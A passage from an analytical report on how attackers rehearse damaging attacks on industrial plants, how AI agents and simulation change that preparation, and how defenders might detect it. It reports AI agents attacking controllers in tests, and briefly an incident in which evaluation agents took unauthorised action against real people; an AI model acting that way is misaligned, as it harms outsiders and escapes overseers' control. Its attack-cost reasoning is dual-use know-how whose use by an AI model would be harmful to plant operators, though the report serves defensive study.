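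Forescout did not compare Claude's performance with and without the device, so its test doesn't show that hardware was essential. It does show that practicing an attack can ruin the hardware. The Nozomi researchers who studied Triton had planned for several copies of the controller for this reason. An attacker who ruined the victim's own PLC while experimenting would have no spare, and the staff would find the dead controller. That would suit someone who only wanted disruption, like the attackers who ruined control devices at Polish wind and solar farms, but it would probably end a covert attempt to cause damage.

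In the 2026 test, the PLC was not controlling a physical process, so Claude needed to understand only the device. Human researchers at Forescout had earlier used the same flaw to show how an attacker might override the safety system of a movable bridge, which they said took substantial expertise and effort.

### What the tests left out

| Test | What the agent acted on | Physical harm | Protections that got in the way | People who might have noticed |
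|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | A simulated control system | Simulated at most | None reported | No active defenders |
| PNNL | A model of a water treatment plant | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Booz Allen | Real controllers and a robotic arm | None reported | Two devices refused a command at least once | None reported |
| Forescout | One real PLC | The PLC itself, by accident | None reported | None reported |

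The only lasting harm in these tests was accidental. Laboratories have good reasons to avoid asking an agent to break things, including an incident at AISI in 2026, when its agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. But if success only requires moving an arm or running a program, the tests cannot show whether an agent would know how to cause damage.

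In all four tests, the agent also practised on the system it was attacking. The tests therefore measured how well an agent performs with live feedback, which an attacker preparing in secret does not have. To test the kind of rehearsal that Cary and Cebul expected, on a learned model, a laboratory would have to keep the agent away from the target until it had finished rehearsing.

A small rig would be enough to start with, such as a heated tank with real controls, a working cut-out and a cheap, easily replaced part, such as a fuse, that is meant to fail. Some agents would practise only on a simulation they had built from the rig's documents and records. Others would practise on a second, identical rig, and a comparison group would not practise. Every agent would then write down what it expected to happen and get one attempt on the target. The agents would start with access to the controls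 so that skill at breaking into networks did not affect the result.

If agents that used only the simulation did as well as those with the second rig, the simulation would have replaced the replica for this task. If they could heat the water as planned but usually failed to blow the fuse, simulation would be enough for learning to control the process but not for learning to cause the damage. In some runs, the laboratory should also change the cut-out's setting from the manufacturer's default and leave the change out of the documents. The second rig would need to keep the default setting, because a real attacker's replica would not include an undocumented change.

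The rig would also need a crew. PNNL (2024) described training sessions in which industry workers faced simulated cyberattacks on scale models of infrastructure, including a model water treatment plant. People with this training could watch the rig's screens and listen to its equipment. Many of their shifts should contain no attack, and some should contain an ordinary fault, because a crew that knows an attack is coming will treat every odd reading as a sign of one.

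Ten attempts for each group would not be enough. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier version in 3 of 10, but two equally capable models with a true success rate of 45 per cent would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The laboratory would need about 42 attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent at the usual significance level. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the computing for three groups would cost about $21,000. Resetting a real tank 126 times, with a rested crew that did not know what to expect, would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

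## What preparation costs with and without a replica

The computing for the AI attempts in that heated-tank experiment would cost about $21,000, roughly the price of two to four second-hand safety controllers. Both sums are far below the best-known estimate of what a destructive attack on a plant has cost.

### Stuxnet's bill

In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet and that Iran spent tens of millions on defence. Slayton called these "order-of-magnitude estimates" and said they were meant partly to show how uncertain such figures are.

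In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe cites Slayton's research for a cost of $300 million over six years. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the true cost could be $100 million or $900 million. The 2024 Dutch investigation put the figure at $1 billion, which Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, described as almost a throwaway remark.

Nobody has published how much of Stuxnet's cost went on centrifuges. The share may have been modest, since the United States already held Libya's machines, although Sanger's sources said the country also built copies. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went on hiding the attack, mostly on the version that raised the gas pressure. If he is right, attackers willing to break centrifuges openly could have spent far less.

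Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that people study unusual cases, such as Chernobyl, because they are influential. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but if Valeriano is right, its cost is a poor guide to what attacks typically cost.

### Equipment and computing

A safety controller of the type that Triton attacked sold for $5,000 to $10,000 on eBay and Alibaba in 2018, according to Dark Reading, and a Chinese shopping site offered the engineering software for about $3. Equipment that does physical work costs more. Krotofil's pump rig cost $50,000, and the Aurora test, which wrecked one generator, cost an estimated $2.8 million. Simulators of particular plants have no list price, because suppliers build each one to order.

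Computing is cheap, although one commentator estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's attempts at AISI's ranges in April 2026 cost $12,500 each. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains that this was a ceiling, because it priced all 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, at the higher rate for writing. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put a run of that length at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos costs five times as much per token, according to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, so its runs probably cost around $425. For models that anyone can download, AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the latter got less far into the network.

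| Item | Published figure | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Stuxnet operation | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Order of magnitude only |
| One second-hand safety controller | $5,000 to $10,000 | Good, but these are 2018 prices |
| Krotofil's pump rig | $50,000 | Good for the rig, but the researchers also had a manufacturer's help |
| Aurora generator test | $2.8 million | An estimate in government papers |
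| Simulator of a particular plant | No standard price | Depends on the plant and its documents |
| AI fitting a model to one small device | $1 to $3.40 a run | Good, but a plant is far more complex |
| AI attempt on a simulated company network | About $1 to $425 | Good for most models, but the top figure is inferred |

The last two rows show the cost of one more attempt after someone else has done the preparation, such as building the range. Forescout's $535.74 bill for adapting an attack program also excludes the cost of the researchers who steered the AI and of the controller it ruined.

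Attackers can also get better results by using more computing power, up to a point. AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points, so even a modest improvement on hard tasks requires many more tokens.

### Engineers, intelligence and time

An attacker needs more than equipment. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, divides what a military cyber command needs into people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. They include developers, testers, linguists, lawyers and specialists on the target organisation. A criminal group doesn't need the lawyers, but to break a particular machine it still needs someone who understands it.

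Smeets separates infrastructure into two kinds. Attackers usually have to discard control infrastructure, such as the servers and web addresses they use during an operation, if the operation fails. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used to target people involved in the 2016 US election. Preparatory infrastructure includes databases of possible targets and ranges for testing, and attackers rarely discard it, even after a failed operation.

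The more often an attacker can reuse a replica, the less it costs per operation. A test bench of common controllers might be useful for years against many targets, but a copy of one refinery's process unit is useful mainly against that refinery. Simulation software is easy to store and reuse, but the attacker has to collect new information about each plant.

That information can cost more than the equipment. In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton argues that skilled labour, rather than technology, made up most of the cost of Stuxnet for both sides, and that the attackers' main expense was intelligence. Plant engineers pass on much of what they know without writing it down, so attackers may have to get it from people on the ground, which is expensive and risky.

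Equipment can be a small share of the cost of preparing an attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that five specialists spend a year preparing an attack on a safety controller, at $200,000 each, and use up four controllers at $10,000 each. The controllers make up about 4 per cent of the total. A perfect emulator would save only $40,000 on a project of just over $1 million, unless it also saved the specialists' time. The share could be much higher if the attackers needed a copy of a whole process unit.

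### When a rehearsal is worth its cost

Let *p*₀ be the chance that an attack succeeds without a rehearsal, *p*₁ the chance with one, and *C* the cost of the rehearsal. Let *V* be what the attackers lose if they fail. That includes the effect they wanted and usually their access to the plant, which may have taken a long time to gain. Cary and Cebul note that some past attackers stayed in a target's systems for as long as seven months before acting. The rehearsal is worth its cost if

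$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > C$$

The following numbers are invented. An attacker would lose $10 million by failing and has a 30 per cent chance of success without rehearsing.

| Rehearsal | Cost | Chance of success | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor simulation | $20,000 | 32% | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Accurate replica | $1.5 million | 60% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Good simulation | $20,000 | 50% | $2 million | $1.98 million |
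| Misleading simulation | $20,000 | 25% | −$500,000 | −$520,000 |

The poor simulation returns ten times its cost and the replica only twice, but the replica leaves the attacker $1.32 million better off. If AI made the poor simulation free, the attacker would gain only another $20,000, so greater accuracy would help the attacker far more than a lower price.

The good simulation is less accurate than the replica but is still the better purchase. For an attacker who already had the simulation, adding the replica would cost $1.5 million and raise the chance of success by only ten percentage points, a gain worth $1 million. In this example, the replica stops being worthwhile once simulation alone raises the chance of success to about 45 per cent, so simulation could replace some replicas well before it matches them.

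The value of a replica or simulation depends as much on what failure would cost the attacker as on its accuracy. If failure would cost only $500,000, the replica would be worth $150,000 and the poor simulation $10,000, so neither would pay for itself. Attackers who hit dozens of sites crudely are often in this position, because they lose little if any one attack fails.

Stuxnet was at the other extreme. Slayton estimated that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year and that the attack delayed it by less than three months, far less than Langner's estimate of two years. Even by Slayton's estimate, the delay could have been worth up to $2.5 billion to the attackers. Each extra percentage point of confidence in the attack's success could then have been worth up to $25 million, which would easily justify breaking some centrifuges in a laboratory.

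The formula assumes that the attack goes ahead whatever the rehearsal reveals, but the attackers could decide to wait and keep their access if the result is discouraging. It also omits the value of winning a president's approval, and *C* should include the risk that purchases leave traces.

Its largest weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. Slayton doubted that analysts could ever predict them with useful precision, because each target and operation is complex in its own way. Valeriano thought war games and cyber ranges could help. In reply, Slayton described asking an organiser of the US National Security Agency's cyber defence exercise in 2015 how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers did not count, because recording attempts would have distracted the people making them. They also considered the exercise too artificial to be a good source of data.

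AI has largely removed the problem of counting attempts, since software can log each one and repeat the exercise a hundred times. But the exercises are still artificial, so an agent's success rate on a range with no defenders is a poor estimate of either probability at a working plant.

### Who gains from cheaper modelling

Cary and Cebul argued in 2020 that machine learning would help only attackers who were already capable, because attackers would still have to steal the historian's data, write code for obscure industrial protocols and put it in the right parts of the network. Attackers would also need industrial expertise, and machine learning would add to the skills required.

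Much of that argument is now out of date. Machine learning takes little skill now that GPT-6.1 Sol can fit a model to a laboratory fermenter for a few dollars. AI has also made it easier to write code for common controllers, as US agencies warned in August 2026. Booz Allen's agents used devices' own protocols without any advice on industrial systems. Stealing data may be getting easier too, because the best models can now break into a well-built company network that nobody is watching. Downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and AISI points out that developers of downloadable models cannot monitor or ban users.

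General engineering knowledge has also become easier to get. Someone who has never worked in a plant can ask a language model why a pump cavitates or how a relief valve works, and usually get a good answer. In 2020 that person would have needed a textbook and an engineer willing to answer questions.

Information about the particular plant is still scarce, however. AI can read stolen files quickly, but those files omit anything the engineers never wrote down. Access is also harder to gain and keep at a plant with alert defenders than on a test range. The AI-assisted attacker in Monterrey found the gateway to a water utility's controls but failed to get through it.

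Validation may be the scarcest of all. Frochte and Schmidt's agents were unreliable at checking their own work, and one model matched every measurement but still created energy from nothing. An experienced engineer might notice this, but a novice probably would not. In the invented example, the novice has paid $20,000 for a simulation and cannot tell whether it is the good one or the misleading one.

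Cary and Cebul's conclusion has therefore held up better than their reasons for it. AI now helps weak attackers reach and stop controllers, but such disruption needs little modelling. Models for causing precise damage are still most useful to people who have the data to build them and the expertise to check them.

Doing without a replica may not save the richest states much money, because a replica is a small part of an operation that costs hundreds of millions. But they could gain time and prepare for more plants at once. Cary and Cebul also suggested that attackers who are more confident in their preparation might attack more often.

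The biggest change may be for mid-level groups that can break into a plant but have few process engineers and no budget for a replica of a process unit. By 2022, according to Smeets, more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command and at least a dozen more were planning to, with little appreciation of the time and resources required. For some of them, AI could supply much of the missing engineering. They would still have to check whether the AI's model of the plant was right, and without a replica the obvious place to do that is the plant itself, where the staff may notice.

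## How preparation is noticed and what simulation would change

Other people could notice an attacker's trials on a live plant. Attackers' other preparations have also left traces with equipment sellers, on test servers and in victims' networks, but defenders have seldom recognised these traces in time.

### Purchases, test files and long stays

Triton's developers may have bought a Triconex safety controller, though Dark Reading reports that it remains unclear how they got even the software. A seller or carrier could have seen such a purchase but would have had little reason to report it, because thousands of sites use the device and need spares. No public account describes anyone noticing one. Centrifuges are far more conspicuous, but the United States already held Libya's and reportedly built others, so no outside seller could have reported a purchase.

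FireEye's best lead on the people behind the Triton intrusion came from test files. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) describes a malware testing environment in which one user had tried out versions of ordinary intrusion tools since at least 2013. The user tested one file in 2014 and again in 2017, less than a week before the group used it in the target's network. Whoever ran the testing environment could have seen these files years before the attack. But they were variants of free software that many security professionals also use, and nothing about them indicated that the target was a refinery. FireEye connected them to the attack afterwards, by matching them to files from the victim's network.

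The longer attackers stay in a network, the more chances defenders have to notice them. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) describes a campaign that used BlackEnergy malware against the operator-screen software of several manufacturers. US officials published alerts about the campaign in 2014, when it had been running since at least 2011. Investigators later found another variant of BlackEnergy in the Ukrainian power system that attackers blacked out in December 2015, so the public warnings did not prevent that attack. Officials spotted a campaign of deceptive emails against American gas pipeline companies much sooner, apparently within months of its start in December 2011, and Hemsley and Fisher report no damage from it.

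The intruders who caused the 2016 Kyiv blackout also left signs that defenders could have found. Slowik argues that, apart from the final industrial stage, they used methods that even a junior security tester would recognise. Nobody stopped them during their 16 days in the control network.

Defenders have had some successes. FireEye found Triton's operators inside a second facility before they did any known harm there. In August 2026, US agencies warned publicly that hackers were preparing to attack Siemens controllers. The agencies believed the hackers were still doing reconnaissance and building tools. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that most users of exposed controllers do not know they are exposed, because an outside supplier introduced the exposure. Those owners could hardly have noticed the preparation themselves. The public record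 probably understates defenders' successes, since a company that removes an intruder early has little reason to announce it.

### Havex and a doubtful shutdown

The Havex malware collected the sort of information that someone modelling a plant would want. It searched networks for servers that used OPC, a standard that lets Windows programs exchange data with control equipment from many manufacturers. It copied tags from these servers, the labels that a plant gives to its readings and outputs. CISA's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014) reports that analysts found no function for controlling equipment.

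Havex spread through emails, compromised websites and infected software on the sites of three industrial suppliers. According to Drives & Controls, one infected product provided remote access to PLCs, and customers downloaded it 250 times before its supplier discovered the problem.

Idaho National Laboratory used public reports to reconstruct 44 early signs of a Havex infection and rated 42 of them "highly perceivable". Office staff and managers could have noticed the attackers' emails, and plant staff could have noticed unusual scanning of industrial devices. Yet attackers used Havex from February 2013 to May 2014, and industry learned that it targeted control equipment only in June 2014, when F-Secure wrote about it. Belden's *Defending Against the Dragonfly Cyber Security Attacks* dates the start of the wider campaign to late 2010 or early 2011.

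The figure of 42 makes detection look easier than it was. The laboratory counted some signs, including the deceptive emails, under more than one heading. It also counted ordinary web requests, which office computers send all day. An analyst who knows about Havex can pick out its requests, but in 2013 defenders did not know what to look for. CISA found that most of 16 common antivirus programs detected the malware, but it published that result after F-Secure had exposed Havex.

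Hemsley and Fisher report that Havex made common OPC software crash intermittently, which CISA had observed in its own tests. Idaho National Laboratory treats such a crash as the event that should have prompted an investigation at an American factory, but it too relies on those tests. Cary and Cebul cite Hemsley and Fisher for the best-known story about Havex, that it was discovered because it shut down a plant, but Hemsley and Fisher's account of Havex mentions no shutdown.

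The story is plausible, because a plant might well shut down if its operators suddenly lost their readings, but without a named plant or a witness it should not count as a known case. Triton is a much better example of an accident exposing attackers' preparation, although even there the first shutdown did not lead investigators to the malware.

### What simulation takes away and what it adds

| Trace | Who could see it | Noticed before the attack? | Effect of simulating instead |
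|---|---|---|---|
| Buying equipment | Sellers, carriers, sometimes customs | No published case | Fewer purchases, though testing for crashes may still take a real device |
| Testing intrusion tools | Whoever runs the test service | Not with Triton | Little change |
| Presence in the victim's network | The plant's IT and control staff, outside investigators | Sometimes | Possibly shorter, with more copying of files |
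| Crashes and shutdowns | Operators, engineers, the manufacturer | Triton's second shutdown exposed it | More likely if trials move to the live plant |

With simulation, attackers would not need to buy equipment, put up test buildings or break machines. Defenders would have lost little warning in the known cases, because there is no published case in which a purchase or a test building alerted anyone. Intelligence services may have had such warnings and kept them secret, in which case they could lose more.

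The traces that remain are mostly at the victim's site, so much of the work of detecting preparation shifts from customs officers and intelligence agencies to plant owners. A large electricity company may have staff who can do this, but a town waterworks with three employees probably does not.

Simulation also makes stolen files more useful. Attackers used to need engineers to piece together drawings, controller programs and historian records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian-linked spies who used Claude throughout their operations, including to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They took a drone vision system's complete software development kit and, after several days of analysis, worked out the product's design, parts list and suppliers. Recovering a product's design is easier than predicting how a refinery will behave in an upset,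 but the case shows that attackers can quickly come to understand equipment from stolen engineering files.

Faster analysis could also shorten the time that attackers spend in a network. Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to reduce the work of piecing information together, though not the range of information that attackers must collect. If defenders have a chance *q* of noticing an intruder each month, their chance of noticing within *n* months is

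$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose *q* is 10 per cent. Over seven months, the longest stay that Cary and Cebul mention, defenders would have a 52 per cent chance of noticing. If AI cut the stay to two months, their chance would fall to 19 per cent, and they would have to raise *q* to about 31 per cent to restore the original odds. The 10 per cent is invented, and real chances vary from month to month, but defenders would clearly need better monitoring to notice shorter stays as often.

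This advantage for attackers is limited because some facts may not be in any file, such as whether the heated tank's cut-out still works at 85 °C. To find out at the factory, an attacker would have to heat the water to that temperature. If the cut-out works, it stops the heater, and staff have an unexplained trip to investigate. Simulation is weakest on damage and the condition of protections, which are also the hardest things to test on a running plant without anyone noticing.

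Staff may still misread what they see, as they did at first at Maroochy and at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. Attackers can also run a trial at a different site with the same equipment, where staff would have no reason to think that anything unusual they saw was practice for an attack elsewhere.

### What AI companies can see

An attacker who prepares with a hosted AI model sends requests to a company that can examine them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources of leads as its own detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, its developer does not receive the requests.

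The broadest published figures cover AI misuse in general. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, including scams and propaganda operations as well as hackers. It found that they used AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new offensive abilities. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that the same people may use several AI models at different stages of their work. In that case, no single provider sees the whole plan.

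*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent sought help developing tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 per cent sought help moving through a victim's network. This is encouraging for early warning, because people usually build tools before they use them. But the share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, partly because more users wanted help inside networks they had already entered. Better detection may also explain some of the rise.

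Guru and colleagues classified the activity using MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Fitting a model to a boiler's records is not an attack technique, so a count based on that catalogue would probably miss it.

Anthropic reports that criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic says it chose the cases it published because they were notable rather than typical, so they don't show how common industrial misuse is. In the Monterrey water utility case, Dragos credits researchers at an outside company, Gambit Security, with recovering the evidence in late February 2026, when the campaign was nearly over.

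Providers would find it much harder to spot an attacker who is modelling a plant than one who is writing malware, because nearly everyone who models a plant is doing legitimate work. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask for such help is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 1,100 people for each attacker it caught. Reviewing them all would be expensive, and blocking them would stop many engineers from doing their jobs.

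Providers have more evidence of a user's intent when the same user also asks for help with stolen passwords or malware, but legitimate defenders ask some of the same questions. Anthropic now blocks some requests automatically and asks people doing riskier defensive work to go through a verification programme, so an engineer who wants to test their employer's controllers may have to apply first.

### Guarding records and engineering files

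Cary and Cebul's first recommendation was to protect the historian. They assigned this to plant operators and pointed them to federal guidance and to NSA security tools that were designed for classified information but are also available to infrastructure companies. The best evidence for their advice is that Chen's team trained its models of the Singapore testbeds on historian data alone. This shows that the records are worth stealing, but not how many attacks better protection would prevent.

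The same reasoning applies to controller programs, wiring diagrams, alarm lists and the files of a plant's own simulator. AI can combine such files, so guarding the historian would achieve much less if the manuals were left on an open office drive.

Owners can also watch for bulk copying. At 16 bytes per timestamped reading, the chemical plant's three-year archive of 1.15 billion readings would take up about 18 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. The plant adds only about 16 megabytes a day, so a request for the whole archive would be more than 1,000 times the size of a request for one day's data and should be easy to spot.

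But the researchers who searched that archive to help tune controllers also needed all of it. An alert followed by a phone call would delay such users by a few minutes, whereas a ban on large requests would prevent their work. Strict limits on access to drawings and programs could do more harm, because an engineer repairing a fault at night may need them immediately. The owner could allow emergency access and review how it was used the next day.

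Copying can also be very quick. In Idaho National Laboratory's timeline, Havex sent out its results about ten minutes after the first crash. An owner who read an alert the next morning would be too late to stop the theft, but could use the alert to see what the thieves had taken and decide which settings to change.

### Watching the network and the process

Because control networks change less than office networks, CISA advises owners to look for anything unusual and to compare the software in their field devices with a clean copy. Dragos, which sells network monitoring, recommends monitoring traffic inside plant networks as well as at their edge, because AI helps intruders exploit weak passwords and open connections quickly. In the Monterrey case an ordinary password kept the attacker out, but prevention is often poor. Weak protection at the network boundary was the most common problem found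 in more than 130 US government assessments of control systems in 2017, as it had been since 2014.

Cary and Cebul also wanted the US government to send specialist teams to look for intruders in plant networks before anything went wrong. They argued that this would exploit the months attackers spend on reconnaissance, though the teams would have less time if AI sped that up. The teams would need the plant owner's consent. They would also need to know the industrial process well enough to avoid disrupting it, so Cary and Cebul suggested that each team specialise in one industry.

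Defenders could detect a live trial by monitoring the process itself for strange behaviour. The Water Defense system detected the attacks by Chen's program on a small testbed this way. A larger plant would need many more rules, and staff would have to update them after each modification to the plant.

The main drawback is the time engineers spend on false alarms. If a plant has 300 unexplained disturbances a year and each takes four hours to investigate, the work would take 1,200 hours, most of one engineer's year. If staff investigated only the disturbances that coincided with an unusual login or a change to a controller's program, and these were 5 per cent of the total, the work would take 60 hours. Idaho National Laboratory's programme encourages this kind of comparison between physical and network events, which might have helped after Triton's first shutdown.

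### Protections that no network can reach

The owner of the heated tank could back up the relief valve with a simple thermostat that cuts the heater's power at 90 °C and has no connection to the PLC. A stolen historian archive might contain no trace of the thermostat, and an attacker who knew about it still could not switch it off remotely.

The case for these devices rests more on physics than on records of attacks they stopped. The owner has to work out which ones the plant needs and pay to inspect them, and some inspections require a shutdown. A badly set device may stop production when nothing is wrong, and engineers can't adjust it from the control room.

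Keeping the settings secret from most of the plant's staff would be dangerous, because operators need to know when the heater will cut out, and a simulator without the thermostat would train them badly. Restricting outside access makes more sense, and the thermostat would still protect the tank if the settings leaked.

### Export and resale controls

Controls on sales are likely to be least effective for common equipment, such as the Triconex controller that Di Pinto's team bought online. Requiring sellers to check every buyer might deter a careless attacker, but it would also delay a factory that urgently needed a spare for a discontinued controller.

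The argument is stronger for rare machines with few legitimate buyers, such as centrifuges, but A. Q. Khan still supplied three countries. Hardware controls also don't affect someone who can learn enough from a model and stolen files.

A cheaper measure is to erase a controller's program and settings before selling it, so that a buyer can use it to learn how the device works, but not how the seller's plant works.
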